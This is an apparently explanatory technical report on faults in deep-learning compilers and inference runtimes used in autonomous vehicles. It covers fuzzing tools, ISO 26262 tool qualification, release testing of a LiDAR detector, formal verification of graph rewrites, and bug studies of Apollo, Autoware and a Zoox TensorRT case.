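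Reprise, the tool that Feng and colleagues published in October 2026, is designed to avoid triggering known bugs again. After each discovery, the researchers write a short pattern describing the operators, shapes and values that trigger the bug. Writing a pattern took them a median of 30 minutes. The generator then replaces any operator that would complete a known pattern. With these patterns, crash reports from 10,000 programs fell from 254 to 25 in TVM and from 594 to 37 in PyTorch's compiler. Reprise found 25 new bugs, 24 of them within one month. Developers have fixed seven, confirmed 12 more and declined to fix one. The experiments show that the patterns reduced repeated reports, but not that they helped to find more distinct bugs.

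| Tool | Software tested | Reference for comparison | Bugs | Share with wrong output | Confirmed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSmith | TVM, ONNX Runtime, TensorRT, PyTorch exporter | PyTorch | 72 | 24% | 58 |
| Isra | TVM, Glow, Sophgo's compiler | The other compilers | 33 | 12% | 19 of 24 new bugs |
| OATest | TVM, ONNX Runtime | Same compiler, other optimisations or hardware | 56 | 14% of confirmed bugs | 42 |
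| Reprise | TVM, PyTorch compiler, ONNX Runtime | Uncompiled execution | 25 | 40% | 19 |
| Scalpel | PaddleInference | PaddlePaddle | 38 | 58% (with NaN) | 10 |
| Scalpel | TensorRT | Training framework | 25 | 64% (with NaN) | None reported |

Wrong outputs make up a much larger share of Scalpel's findings than of the other tools' findings. Differences between the runtimes may explain some of this, but counting every network separately would also raise the share. Developers confirmed about three-quarters or more of the new bugs found by the four general tools, compared with about a quarter of those Scalpel found in PaddleInference.

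### Bugs that real networks may never trigger

Fuzzers try unusual combinations because ordinary ones already work, so many of the bugs they find have narrow triggers. In one of Feng and colleagues' cases, TVM crashed when a program found the index of the smallest value along a dimension of length one and then converted that index to FP32. In another, ONNX Runtime returned −0.0 instead of 0.0 for the absolute value of a constant zero. The two values compare as equal, so the error matters only if a later operator depends on the sign.

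For this reason, Sophgo's developers did not fix two of the bugs that Isra found. One occurred when the weights of a convolution were an input to the network instead of constants, and the developers assumed that users would not build a network that way. This is a reasonable argument for a vehicle, because a car runs a small set of fixed networks, and the bug cannot occur if none of them contains the trigger.

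The argument is weaker when the trigger depends on the input, as with PyTorch's cancelling sum. A network may contain the affected operators for years before a sensor frame supplies the values that trigger the bug. Developers also replace their networks, and the next one may contain a triggering combination of operators that the current one lacks.

Some bugs found by fuzzing also affect users. A month after Liu and colleagues reported that TVM could not import a certain matrix-vector multiplication, users ran into the same failure and asked for a fix. They also reported that TVM confused 32-bit and 64-bit integers. Developers and contributors merged 12 fixes for such errors within five months, and one of these errors had blocked networks in production.

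How often a fuzzer triggers a bug does not indicate how often the bug would occur on the road. One TVM crash appeared in two of Reprise's 10,000 programs, and another in 216. These rates reflect how the generator combines operators. NeuRI's 10,000 programs crashed ONNX Runtime hundreds of times, whereas Reprise's 10,000 never did.

Generated networks can also miss bugs that real ones trigger. NNSmith's networks usually have ten operators and Isra's have at most ten in the bug-finding tests, so they put little pressure on memory and give the compiler few long chains to optimise. Reprise covered 21% of the code branches in the measured parts of TVM, and a smaller share in the other two compilers. Outsiders cannot measure coverage of TensorRT because it is closed-source, so a fuzzer that finds nothing there may not have reached the faulty code.

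For a vehicle developer, the most useful product of fuzzing may be the list of bug triggers, which takes minutes to check against a production network. Developers can also test variants of the production network by changing one operator or shape at a time, much as Scalpel does with backbones. These variants stay close to the network that the vehicle will run, so a bug in one of them is more likely to matter than a bug in a random graph. Neither method replaces an acceptance test of the production network on the vehicle's own chip.

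## Qualifying the toolchain before release

Fuzzing can show that a compiler has bugs, but before releasing a car, a developer needs evidence that a specific network still works after a specific compiler has processed it. Much of the car industry's procedure for this comes from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. Under the standard, each safety requirement is assigned an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. The current edition, from 2018, has no rules specific to neural networks, so developers apply its general rules to software such as TensorRT.

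### The compiler as a tool, the runtime as a component

A deep-learning compiler normally runs in the developer's office, so ISO 26262 treats it as a software tool, like a C compiler or a text editor. The standard grades each tool on two scales, which Analog Devices summarises in a guide for engineers. Tool impact is TI1 if the developer can argue that a fault in the tool cannot introduce an error into the safety-related software or hide one that is already there. Otherwise it is TI2. Tool error detection is TD1 if the developer has high confidence that something will prevent or catch the tool's wrong output, TD2 if the confidence is medium, and TD3 in all other cases. Together they give a tool confidence level (TCL):

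| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. For a TCL2 or TCL3 tool, the developer has to justify relying on it. The standard accepts a record of successful past use, an assessment of how the supplier developed the tool, validation of the tool by testing, or evidence that the supplier followed a safety standard. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL C or D, it recommends the last two most strongly. Past use is a weak argument for network compilers because it counts only for comparable versions and uses, and these compilers change every few months.

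Arm, which designs processors and sells compilers for them, says that a compiler toolchain would generally be TCL3, a debugger TCL2 and an editor TCL1. But the level depends on how a company uses the tool. Bagnara's *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* describes the level as the confidence required of a tool in a given tool chain and for a given use. The same TensorRT builder can therefore be TCL3 at one company and TCL1 at another that checks its output more thoroughly.

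The runtime runs in the car on every frame, so the standard treats it as part of the vehicle's software, and it takes on the ASIL of the functions that depend on it. Its supplier can develop it under the standard's software rules from the start, or the carmaker can qualify an existing runtime as a software component. Qualification requires a specification of what the component does, tests that cover the specification in normal operation and in failure, and a list of known errors with their consequences. It applies to one version in one configuration. Anyone qualifying PaddleInference would probably have to produce most of this evidence themselves.

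If the car builds its own engine, as Autoware can do on first launch, the builder becomes part of the vehicle software, and a test in the office checks a different engine from the one the car uses. NVIDIA's safety package for vehicles prevents this because it contains no builder. According to NVIDIA, developers must build engines for QNX Safety, the safety-certified operating system, on the standard version of QNX.

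### Grading a network compiler

When a developer uses TensorRT to build an engine for a pedestrian detector, a wrong fusion can put an error into the engine, so the tool impact is TI2. If the developer ships the engine without checking it, the error will probably go undetected, so the tool error detection is TD3 and the tool confidence level is TCL3. The developer must then qualify the builder. Because its code is closed, they can either rely on evidence from NVIDIA or validate the builder with their own tests.

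Now suppose that a script runs 10,000 recorded frames through the engine and through PyTorch after every build, and rejects the engine if the detections differ too much. It would catch a wrong padding rule on the first frame. A bug that affects one frame in 100,000 is another matter. The chance that the test includes such a frame is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

so the test misses the bug about nine times out of ten. At ten frames a second, a car would meet it about once every 2.8 hours. Medium confidence, and so TCL2, seems a fair grade for this test.

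With 300,000 frames, or about eight hours of recordings, the chance of triggering the bug rises to 95% if the frames are independent. Consecutive frames look much alike, however, so the developer needs recordings from many places and conditions. A developer who also tests individual kernels with extreme values might argue for TD1 and skip qualification. The standard does not specify how many frames amount to high confidence, so the developer and the assessor have to agree on a number.

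If the script compares the engine with the ONNX file, it misses every error the exporter introduced, so the exporter needs its own grade. Comparing the engine with the original PyTorch network covers both tools.

The comparison script can fail to detect an error, so it is a TI2 tool as well. For example, averaging the differences can hide a lost pedestrian detection. One way to check the script is to give it deliberately broken engines, with shifted padding or a wrong quantisation scale, and confirm that it rejects them.

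### Why software has no hourly failure target

ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for dangerous random hardware failures, such as fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D and fewer than 10⁻⁷ at ASIL C, but none for software bugs. Chips of the same type age and fail at a fairly steady rate, which their maker can estimate from stress tests and field returns. Software doesn't age, and whether it fails depends on its input, so its failure rate varies with where and when the car drives. For example, an inference engine limited to 60,000 occupied LiDAR cells may never fail on motorways but fail daily in a crowded city centre.

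It would also be impractical to measure such a low rate by driving. If a fleet drives N hours without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would therefore take 300 million hours without a failure, or 82 years for a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day. A new inference engine would restart the count. Butler and Finelli's argument about testing time for life-critical software leads to the same conclusion.

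For systematic faults, ISO 26262 prescribes development methods, reviews and tests that become stricter from ASIL A to ASIL D. Assessors can grade the same product differently for systematic and random faults. NVIDIA's Orin chip, for example, meets the ASIL D requirements for systematic faults but only ASIL B for random ones, according to NVIDIA's *Driving Toward a Safer Future*. An ASIL D rating for an inference runtime describes how carefully the supplier developed and checked it, and does not mean the runtime fails less than once in 100 million hours.

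### What the newer standards add

Several newer documents deal with AI or with hazards that ISO 26262 leaves out:

| Document | Current edition | Relevance to conversion |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, safety of the intended functionality | 2022 | Covers hazards from a system that works as designed but not well enough |
| ISO/PAS 8800, safety and AI in road vehicles | 2024 | Adds safety requirements for AI components and asks for confidence in the frameworks and tools used to build them |
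| ISO/IEC TR 5469, functional safety and AI systems | 2024 | Classifies AI technology by how far existing safety standards can apply to it |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, the follow-up to TR 5469 | In development, according to NVIDIA | Is to turn the report's ideas into requirements |

NVIDIA's safety report also lists ISO/PAS 8800 as in development, but ISO published it in December 2024, so the report's entry for TS 22440 may be out of date too. A PAS (publicly available specification) is a preliminary document that ISO can later replace with a full standard. TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no binding requirements.

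Problems introduced by model conversion can fall under either ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. If an INT8 engine misses distant pedestrians because eight bits are too coarse, the software has worked as designed and ISO 21448 applies. ISO 26262 applies if the cause is a malfunction, such as the runtime using the wrong scale. A developer who sees only a lower detection score cannot tell which standard's procedure to follow, so comparing the engine with another FP16 or INT8 implementation helps with the paperwork as well as with debugging.

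ISO/PAS 8800 matters most for developers who previously treated the training framework as research software. PyTorch and the exporter determine what runs in the car, and PyTorch is also the reference for the comparison test. A fault in PyTorch could produce both a wrong network and a matching wrong reference output, so the test might miss it. TR 5469 places a technology in Class I if developers can apply existing functional safety standards to it in full. A compiler or runtime is ordinary software and arguably belongs in Class I, even when the network it processes does not.

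### Releasing one detector

Suppose a company wants to release an FP16 version of a LiDAR detector for a fleet of 1,000 cars. The limits and fleet sizes below are illustrative because carmakers rarely publish their full release procedures, but NVIDIA's documents show why each step is necessary.

The company first freezes the versions of everything that affects the engine: the exporter, the ONNX operator set, TensorRT, CUDA, the driver, the calibration frames and the saved kernel timings. It stores a checksum of the finished engine to confirm that each car runs the same file. Version numbers alone are not reliable enough. NVIDIA lists a fault in TensorRT 11.0.1 for DriveOS in which the program that times kernels on the vehicle's chip reports the wrong TensorRT version.

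**Comparison with the training framework.** Engineers run the same frames through the PyTorch model, the exported ONNX file in ONNX Runtime, and the TensorRT engine. A difference between PyTorch and ONNX Runtime points to the exporter, and one that appears only in the engine points to TensorRT. They then compare outputs layer by layer to find where the difference begins. Reading intermediate values can change which operators TensorRT merges, so the company uses the engine built for this comparison only to locate faults and bases its decision to accept or reject on tests of the unmodified engine.

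NVIDIA plans to add a "reference checker" that avoids this problem. It will run each compiled kernel on the target board with a set of boundary cases and compare the results with an independent calculation on a CPU. If a difference exceeds the tolerance, the tool will identify the affected layer. It will not check speed, and it may miss a wrong graph rewrite because a kernel can correctly compute an operation that the compiler should not have put there.

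**An error budget.** The company needs a limit on how far the engine may differ from PyTorch. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, derive one from the accuracy requirement. They work at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. Let f be the true value, f₁ the training framework's output and f₂ the engine's output. For every test input,

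|f − f₂| ≤ |f − f₁| + |f₁ − f₂|

Suppose the requirement allows a distance error of 50 centimetres and PyTorch's largest error on the test set is 42. The engine then meets the requirement on those frames if it stays within 8 centimetres of PyTorch. FP16 rounding at 90 metres uses up about 3 of those 8 centimetres. If PyTorch's largest error were 50 centimetres, the engine would have to match it exactly.

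If conversion changes no class score by more than ε, an object's predicted class can change only if its two highest scores are less than 2ε apart. If 30 out of 10,000 test objects meet that condition, conversion can reduce accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

One of the paper's formulas seems to underestimate how much the mean squared error can rise. It gives a limit of ε² + 2ε × |bias|, where the bias is the average signed error. Suppose PyTorch places one car 1 metre too far away and another 1 metre too near, so the bias is zero, and the engine makes both errors 10 centimetres larger. The mean squared error rises from 1.00 to 1.21, but the formula allows a rise of only 0.01. Using the mean absolute error instead of the bias gives the correct limit of 0.21. These limits apply only to the frames in the test set, so a bug with a rare trigger can still go undetected.

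**Replay on the target chip.** Next, the company replays recorded drives on the vehicle's own computer while all the other networks run, because memory and timing problems may not appear when the detector runs alone. Engineers match the engine's boxes with PyTorch's and set limits for objects:

| Check | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians within 30 m that PyTorch tracks and the engine loses | None |
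| Pedestrians beyond 60 m that PyTorch finds and the engine misses | 0.5% |
| Extra objects that only the engine reports | 0.5% |
| Position difference between matched boxes | 8 cm |
| NaN or infinite values in the raw output | None |
| Time from sensor frame to list of boxes, slowest 0.1% of frames | 80 ms |

The limit for nearby pedestrians applies to tracks, because harmless rounding can remove a borderline box from a single frame. A separate limit for distant pedestrians prevents gains at short range from hiding losses at long range.

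A recording cannot show how other road users would have reacted if the car had braked differently, so developers also use hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which they connect the vehicle's computer to a simulator that responds to its commands. NVIDIA's safety report describes both replaying recordings and hardware-in-the-loop testing. In a product brief for its Halos safety system, NVIDIA (2025) mentions two million end-to-end integration tests a day but does not specify what they compare.

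Replay should use the production operating system. In TensorRT 11.0.1 for DriveOS, some engines that use sine and cosine may fail to load on QNX Safety. Many transformers use these functions to encode positions. NVIDIA's workaround is to use the proxy runtime, an uncertified version of the safety runtime for development computers, on standard QNX. A developer who tested only there would not see the failure.

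The company should repeat the whole comparison and replay after each compiler update. A TensorRT update requires rebuilding the engine, because the 11.0.1 safety runtime accepts only engines from version 11.0.1. New versions can also change the builder's defaults. Version 11 may produce an engine that needs several queues of GPU work, and an application written for version 10 can fail when it runs such an engine. TensorRT 11.0.1 for DriveOS also lacks support for the DLA accelerator, so networks that use it must move to the GPU or stay on version 10. A driver update may leave the engine file unchanged but can still affect timing and memory, so it also requires a replay.

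**Staged rollout.** Even a thorough replay can miss rare triggers. A bug triggered once in 10,000 hours of driving would occur about once a day across the full fleet. If the company first installs the engine in ten cars that each drive ten hours a day, they cover 1,400 hours in two weeks and have a 13% chance of encountering the trigger. With 100 cars, the chance is 75%. Releasing in stages thus limits exposure to common faults, but it detects a silent error only if the cars record enough data for engineers to compare the engine's outputs with PyTorch's later.

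The company also needs a way to roll back the release. The old engine will not run in the new safety runtime, so each car has to restore the old engine and runtime together.

### What assessors have examined at NVIDIA

TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, does most of the assessments of NVIDIA's vehicle products. In *Safe Travels*, NVIDIA's announcement of the DRIVE OS 5.2 certification, Burke states that TÜV SÜD found the operating system suitable for safety-related uses up to ASIL B. Wessling (2022) reported the same result that December in *NVIDIA DRIVE OS earns safety certification*. In January 2025, NVIDIA said the next version, DriveOS 6.0, would conform to ASIL D "upon certification release", and its product brief from that May lists the system as certified.

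NVIDIA says Halos Core, the next generation of DriveOS, complies with ASIL D and includes "safety-certified support" for CUDA and TensorRT. The announcement does not name the assessor, but GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety* identifies TÜV SÜD as the certifier.

| Product | Assessor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Development processes for DRIVE | TÜV SÜD | ASIL D |
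| Xavier chip | TÜV SÜD | ASIL D for systematic faults, ASIL C for random faults |
| Orin chip | TÜV SÜD | ASIL D for systematic faults, ASIL B for random faults |
| Orin board | TÜV SÜD | ASIL D, concept assessment only |
| Thor chip | TÜV SÜD | Inspected, no level given by GamesBeat |
| DRIVE OS 5.2 | TÜV SÜD | Up to ASIL B |
| DriveOS 6.0 | TÜV SÜD | ASIL D |
| Halos Core | TÜV SÜD | ASIL D |
| DRIVE AV, NVIDIA's driving software | TÜV Rheinland | Assessed against UN safety requirements for complex electronics, no ASIL given |
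| TensorRT builder | None named publicly | No public result |

The DRIVE OS certificate appears to cover only part of TensorRT, although Burke lists the TensorRT software kit as part of DRIVE OS. For DRIVE OS 6.0 and 7.2, the package for the safety-certified system contains the safety runtime, header files and documentation. The builder, which contains the optimiser, comes in separate packages for development systems. The public documents therefore indicate that the certified operating system includes a TensorRT runtime, but they don't show that an assessor has examined the optimiser. The runtime's rating is also uncertain. In slides for a Linux conference, NVIDIA (2025) describes DRIVE OS as certified "up to ASIL D", which leaves room for components with lower ratings.

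NVIDIA may well have given customers more evidence privately. Its *Migrating Safety Runtime Code from TensorRT 10.x to 11.x* refers to a safety tools manual for its "Deep Learning Inference SEooC". An SEooC, or safety element out of context, is a component that a supplier develops under ISO 26262 before knowing which vehicle will use it. The supplier assumes certain requirements, and the carmaker has to check that they hold in the actual car. In the forum thread *Is there a Safety Manual available for ISO26262 use*, a user who asked for a manual was told that the public developer releases are not safety releases and to contact an NVIDIA representative.

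Several tools check the builder's output. NVIDIA's *TensorRT 11.0.0* reference describes a consistency checker that confirms a file is a valid engine, but mentions no check of numerical results. A kernel checker examines the program code of the generated kernels. Until version 10, TensorRT could also compare a network with a fixed list of permitted operations before building. NVIDIA removed this step in version 11 because the list rejected some networks that the builder could handle. The builder alone now determines whether a network stays within the limits for safety use, so carmakers depend more on the builder being correct.

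Certification doesn't mean that a runtime has no bugs. In March 2024, before NVIDIA announced the final certification of DriveOS 6.0, its release notes for TensorRT 8.6.13 listed a fix for a fault that could make some networks with softmax layers fail when the system switched to its operational state. In the July 2026 notes for DriveOS 7.2.5, NVIDIA describes support for the safety package as limited and warns of possible runtime errors and lower accuracy on QNX Safety. A carmaker therefore has to check exactly which release a certificate covers.

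NVIDIA also runs an inspection lab, accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, that checks whether partners have integrated its products safely. According to NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the lab's reports and certificates support independent certification of the partner's system. They don't replace that certification, and the lab itself isn't independent of NVIDIA. None of these assessments covers the standard TensorRT runtime that Autoware uses.

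### Defining exactly what a network computes

Testing checks a network's behaviour on a sample of inputs, while the methods below try to rule out whole classes of error. They all need an exact definition of what the network should compute, which an ONNX file does not fully provide.

Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail in the description. SL0 uses ordinary mathematics with exact numbers. SL1 adds the number formats and says what happens on overflow. SL2 fixes the order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations used for functions such as the exponential. SL3 also fixes how the hardware carries out each step, including rounding and fused multiply-add instructions, so that the vehicle can reproduce the training framework's output bit for bit. Higher levels leave a smaller difference between the two programs but take more work and restrict the compiler more.

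SL2 would already remove much of TensorRT's freedom to choose kernels by speed. In a less demanding test on Airbus's own use cases, Valot and colleagues report that the converted models could meet the same accuracy requirements as the originals, even at reduced precision or on embedded hardware. They designed the method for aviation, where draft guidance for machine learning so far covers only systems whose failure would have "major" or "minor" consequences, the less severe categories.

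ONNX has a working group on a safety-related profile, known as SONNX. It aims to select a subset of operators and specify each one unambiguously, so that the exporter and the compiler interpret defaults the same way. This would directly address the Softmax and padding errors. Most of the effort is expert labour, because someone has to write and review a specification for every operator and data type. Tests written from a specification also need many cases. *Sionnx* (2019) noted that ONNX then relied on a few handwritten tests per operator, and it proposed generating them automatically. The ONNX developers had needed more than 60 lines of Python to emulate one recurrent layer, the LSTM, for the existing tests.

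Developers can test TensorRT's closed-source kernels against a SONNX definition, but they cannot inspect the code to confirm that it follows the definition. If the specification allows a rounding tolerance, kernels that meet it can still give slightly different results.

### Generating simple, predictable code

Another approach avoids the complex compiler. ACETONE, a tool from ONERA, turns a trained network into plain C code for a processor core. The code follows the network's description operator by operator, and its results match the training framework's to within numerical error. Its simple structure lets engineers calculate an upper bound on its execution time instead of only measuring typical runs. An ordinary C compiler still has to translate the code, but the industry has established methods for qualifying C compilers.

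Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) extended the tool to several cores in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*. They treat each layer as a task with a known worst-case time and each transfer between cores as a delay, and calculate a fixed schedule before the program runs. The schedule may run a layer twice to avoid a transfer. Suppose layer A takes 1 millisecond and feeds layers B and C, which take 3 milliseconds each, and a transfer takes 2. With A and B on one core and C on another, C waits for A's result to arrive and finishes after 6 milliseconds. If A runs on both cores, no transfer is needed, and B and C both finish after 4 milliseconds.

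The method handles several hundred tasks efficiently. Its timing analysis adds a margin for delays when cores compete for memory, without studying these delays in detail, so the limit holds only if the margin is large enough. ACETONE also accepts only feed-forward networks, such as convolutional ones, and the board's memory limits their size. The paper's running example, LeNet-5, has about 60,000 weights and recognises handwritten digits.

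The main drawback for a car is speed. ACETONE is meant for small and medium-sized networks on aircraft, where the industry is not yet ready for dedicated accelerators, according to the ACETONE paper. A large LiDAR or camera detector would be far too slow on a few processor cores. A car could still use such code for a small independent network, for example one that checks whether the road directly ahead is clear, and keep TensorRT for the main detector.

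### Proving rewrites and checking each compilation

A graph rewrite replaces one expression with another that should be equal, and a program can try to prove that they are equal for all inputs. A solver would soon find a counterexample to TVM's faulty simplification, which ignored the rounding down between a division and a multiplication. It could also show that fusing a convolution with batch normalisation produces an equal expression.

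*TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proved 115 of 175 rewrite rules from XLA's algebraic simplifier for tensors of any size and number of dimensions. The closest earlier automatic tool could express only 18 of them. Each rule needs to be proved only once, however many networks are compiled, but somebody has to restate it in the prover's language. The proof does not apply to the compiler's code if that code differs from the restated rule.

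Proofs in exact arithmetic do not cover rounding errors. They can show that PyTorch's replacement of a softmax sum with 1 is correct, although the original program can return slightly less than 1. They can also show that any reordering of a sum is correct, although reordering can change the rounded result. Requiring identical FP32 results would rule out most useful rewrites, so developers still need to set a numerical tolerance and test against it.

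Graph-level proofs also miss errors introduced below the graph. In Google's fusion bug, a kernel overwrote a partial sum. The compiler introduced the error while generating code for a legitimate fusion, so a proof that the fusion was mathematically valid would not have found it.

Translation validation checks each compilation instead of proving the compiler correct. A checker tries to show that the compiled network is equivalent to the original. It catches errors from any part of the compiler, as long as it can read the compiled network, and the compiler's own code can stay complicated. The check must run again for every build, but a carmaker that releases a few networks a month could probably accept hours of computation for each.

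Bang, Nam and colleagues (2022), in *SMT-Based Translation Validation for Machine Learning Compiler*, applied translation validation to MLIR, a framework that many deep-learning compilers use. They validated high-level transformations of two small image classifiers, SqueezeNet and MobileNet, and a text classifier, after splitting the models into parts the solver could handle. Because their checker models floating-point arithmetic loosely, it can reject a correct transformation, and engineers may then have to examine false alarms.

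With an open compiler such as TVM, developers can save the network after each optimisation and check one step at a time. A TensorRT engine is a binary file with kernels whose code NVIDIA does not publish, so an outside checker has no readable program to compare with the ONNX file. Only NVIDIA could prove its rewrites correct or validate its compilations this way, so a carmaker that uses TensorRT has to rely on numerical comparison and whatever evidence NVIDIA supplies.

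## How often these bugs occur in driving software

Public records do not show how often a compiler or runtime bug affects a car on the road. Researchers have counted the bugs that developers fixed in Apollo and Autoware, but their categories do not separate the inference runtime from the code around it. Recall notices cover cars on the road but seldom identify the layer of software at fault. The best-documented cases, a TensorRT bug at a robotaxi company and a 2021 Tesla recall, do not establish a rate.

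### Bug fixes in Apollo and Autoware

The first large count of bugs in Apollo and Autoware covers both projects up to July 2019. Garcia and colleagues started from 16,851 commits (saved changes to the code) and searched the accepted changes for words such as "fix", "error" and "fault". Two researchers separately read each of the 766 matching changes, then agreed on the bug's cause, its symptom and the part of the software it affected. The study found 499 bugs, 243 in Apollo and 256 in Autoware. Without duplicates, Autoware had 211.

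The table shows the counts closest to the subject. The rows overlap because a single bug can be a memory mistake, a crash and a perception bug.

| Group of bugs | Number | Share of 499 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, all parts | 83 | 16.6% |
| Object detection only | 55 | 11.0% |
| Crashes, anywhere in the software | 53 | 10.6% |
| Crashes in perception | 20 | 4.0% |
| Numerical errors | 29 | 5.8% |
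| Misuse of memory | 15 | 3.0% |
| Misuse of an external interface | 6 | 1.2% |

The last row covers mistakes that Apollo's or Autoware's developers made when calling other software, such as passing a wrong setting, so it does not include bugs inside TensorRT or PaddleInference. "Numerical errors" include any wrong calculation in the driving code, not only rounding in a network. Only one of the 29 numerical errors caused a crash, but 14 affected how the vehicle drove or located itself. By contrast, ten of the 15 memory mistakes caused crashes.

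The method also classifies each bug by the change that fixed it, which may be far from the fault. If TensorRT returned wrong values for one layer, Autoware's developers had to install another version or rewrite the layer. A researcher reading that change would probably have classified the bug as incorrect configuration or an incorrect algorithm, the two largest groups, with 136 and 139 bugs.

For the older software, the bug counts give a rough upper limit on runtime bugs. Of the 55 object-detection bugs, 16 were errors in building or installing the driving software. The other 39, about 8% of the total, include mistakes in the code around the networks, so runtime bugs were probably a small part of what developers fixed in object detection. Some could also be among the bugs in shared tools or in networks that predict movement.

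Few of the bug reports mention consequences on the road. Garcia and colleagues note that reports of software crashes rarely indicate whether the crash would affect safe driving, and only five of the 499 bugs had an explicit safety or security label.

A newer study covers changes up to November 2023, after the Autoware project had released a major new version of its software. Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, selected 1,331 fixes from 15,099 proposed changes, 338 in Apollo and 993 in Autoware. They sorted the fixes by the kind of repair. Improvements to path planning were the largest group, at 22.9%, followed by corrections to the way data pass between functions, at 13.6%. The groups in which a repair for a runtime problem might appear are much smaller:

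| Kind of repair | Apollo | Autoware | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration and environment | 7.2% | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| Updating an outside library | 5.2% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Interpreting sensor data | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Real-time data processing | 2.8% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Use of memory, processing power and bandwidth | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

These percentages are shares of labels, not of bugs, because one fix could receive several labels. Path-planning repairs account for 548 labels in the planning software, or 22.9% of the total, so the 1,331 fixes must have received roughly 2,400 labels. The 0.6% in the last row is therefore only about 14 labels.

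Chen and colleagues included only fixes that changed a single file, to avoid changes that fixed several bugs at once. That rule probably excludes many conversion bugs, because a developer who replaces a faulty detector may have to change the network file, the settings file and the file with the code that decodes the detector's output.

Chen and colleagues found that 166 fixes, or 12.5%, corrected misused interfaces. In the earlier study, misuse of internal and external interfaces together caused 11 of 499 bugs, or 2.2%. This difference is more likely to come from labelling than from developers becoming more careless, since the earlier study labelled causes and Chen and colleagues labelled repairs. Memory repairs changed little, from 3.0% of bugs in the earlier study to 2.3% of fixes in the later one.

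Research code does not provide a better count of these bugs. *From Leaderboard to Deployment* (2026) examines code quality in 178 repositories of perception models from the KITTI and nuScenes rankings. It reports, for instance, that five types of issue account for almost 80% of the security issues found. The study covers the code from which a developer would export a network, but not the resulting engine.

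### What users report

Individual bug reports are more detailed, but they often don't show whether the runtime was at fault. Ecosyste.ms' *ApolloAuto/apollo issues and pull requests* lists about 90 issues that Apollo users opened over roughly seven months to mid-2025. None of the titles names TensorRT or PaddleInference. At least eight describe a perception module that fails to run or finds nothing. For example, a traffic-light module stops with an illegal memory access, a camera detector crashes when it receives seven camera channels, and LiDAR perception produces no output on a test recording. Each failure could come from the runtime, but it could equally come from a missing file, a wrong camera setting or the network itself.

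One Apollo report shows how easily a reader could draw the wrong conclusion. cirobrignolo (2024), in *Perception Traffic Light module run failed*, wanted to run the traffic-light detector on a private video and tried three vehicle configurations. The process died each time, and the launcher printed nearly the same line about it:

- In the first attempt, Apollo's inference code tried to load the network's weights and could not find the file.
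- In the second, the settings referred to a camera that did not exist.
- In the third, a camera calibration file was missing.

The first log ends inside Apollo's inference functions, so a text search would count it as a runtime crash, even though the problem was an incomplete installation. Zou and colleagues avoided most such miscounts in their log search because every network had already run in the training framework.

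Some Autoware reports name TensorRT. In 2026 a user of release 1.7.1 could not build two detectors on an NVIDIA AGX Orin developer kit. For BEVFusion, the builder found no kernel for a merged convolution, although the log also contained "Engine build completed". For TransFusion, the process died during the build. Another error in the log indicated that there was no code the GPU could run, so the software package may not have matched the computer. Both failures happened before any driving.

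*TensorFlow TLR Occasionally Crashes*, a report on a much older Autoware release, describes a traffic-light recogniser that ran in TensorFlow and crashed at certain points on a drive. The map listed many lights more than once, and the reporter suspected that this gave the program too many to process. Nobody had confirmed that cause, but a recording reproduced the crash reliably.

An hourly crash rate averaged across routes would be a poor guide to how often this bug occurs on a given route. If 50 cars each passed a point with duplicate lights twice a day, the bug would crash the recogniser 100 times a day on that route and never on a route without duplicate lights.

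Other failures take longer to appear. In *Questions about the CUDA Runtime*, a user reports a TensorRT failure in April 2026 on a Jetson Orin NX that was running one network on its GPU and three on its DLA accelerator. The failure came at random intervals, at the earliest after one or two days. The post does not mention a vehicle. If such a failure occurred once in 48 hours on average, an eight-hour test would have only a 15% chance of seeing it:

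1 − e^(−8/48) ≈ 0.15

If a bug appears only after the program has run for a long time without a restart, it may never appear in a car that restarts every morning but could appear in a robotaxi that runs long shifts.

Users report silent errors mainly when they have a second version of the software to compare. In *BEVFusion for TensorRT 8.4*, the user's detector found nothing with version 8.4 but worked with version 8.5, although both builds had finished successfully. The user compared intermediate results and traced the difference to the engine that combines camera and LiDAR features. A developer with only version 8.4 could easily have blamed the network or its training.

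### A TensorRT bug at a robotaxi company

The clearest public example of a runtime bug in a commercial driving network comes from Zoox, which runs most of its vehicles' networks with TensorRT. In an article that NVIDIA published, Zoox engineers describe comparing engines from different versions of TensorRT and finding a slight loss of quality in semantic segmentation, which labels each pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on.

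To find the cause, the engineers used a tool that converts the network repeatedly, each time ending at a different operator, and compares the result with TensorFlow's on the same input. They ran it for versions 5.1 and 7.0 and plotted the median error at each layer. Judging by the errors, the problem was in the upsampling layers, which enlarge a coarse grid of results to a finer one. The engineers reproduced it in a smaller network and reported it to NVIDIA, which fixed it in version 7.1.

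The Zoox article mentions no effect on a car and does not state whether the faulty engine was ever used outside the office. Still, the case shows that TensorRT bugs can affect real driving networks, not only networks made by a test generator. The loss was small enough that a company without a layer-by-layer comparison might have accepted it as a normal result of an upgrade.

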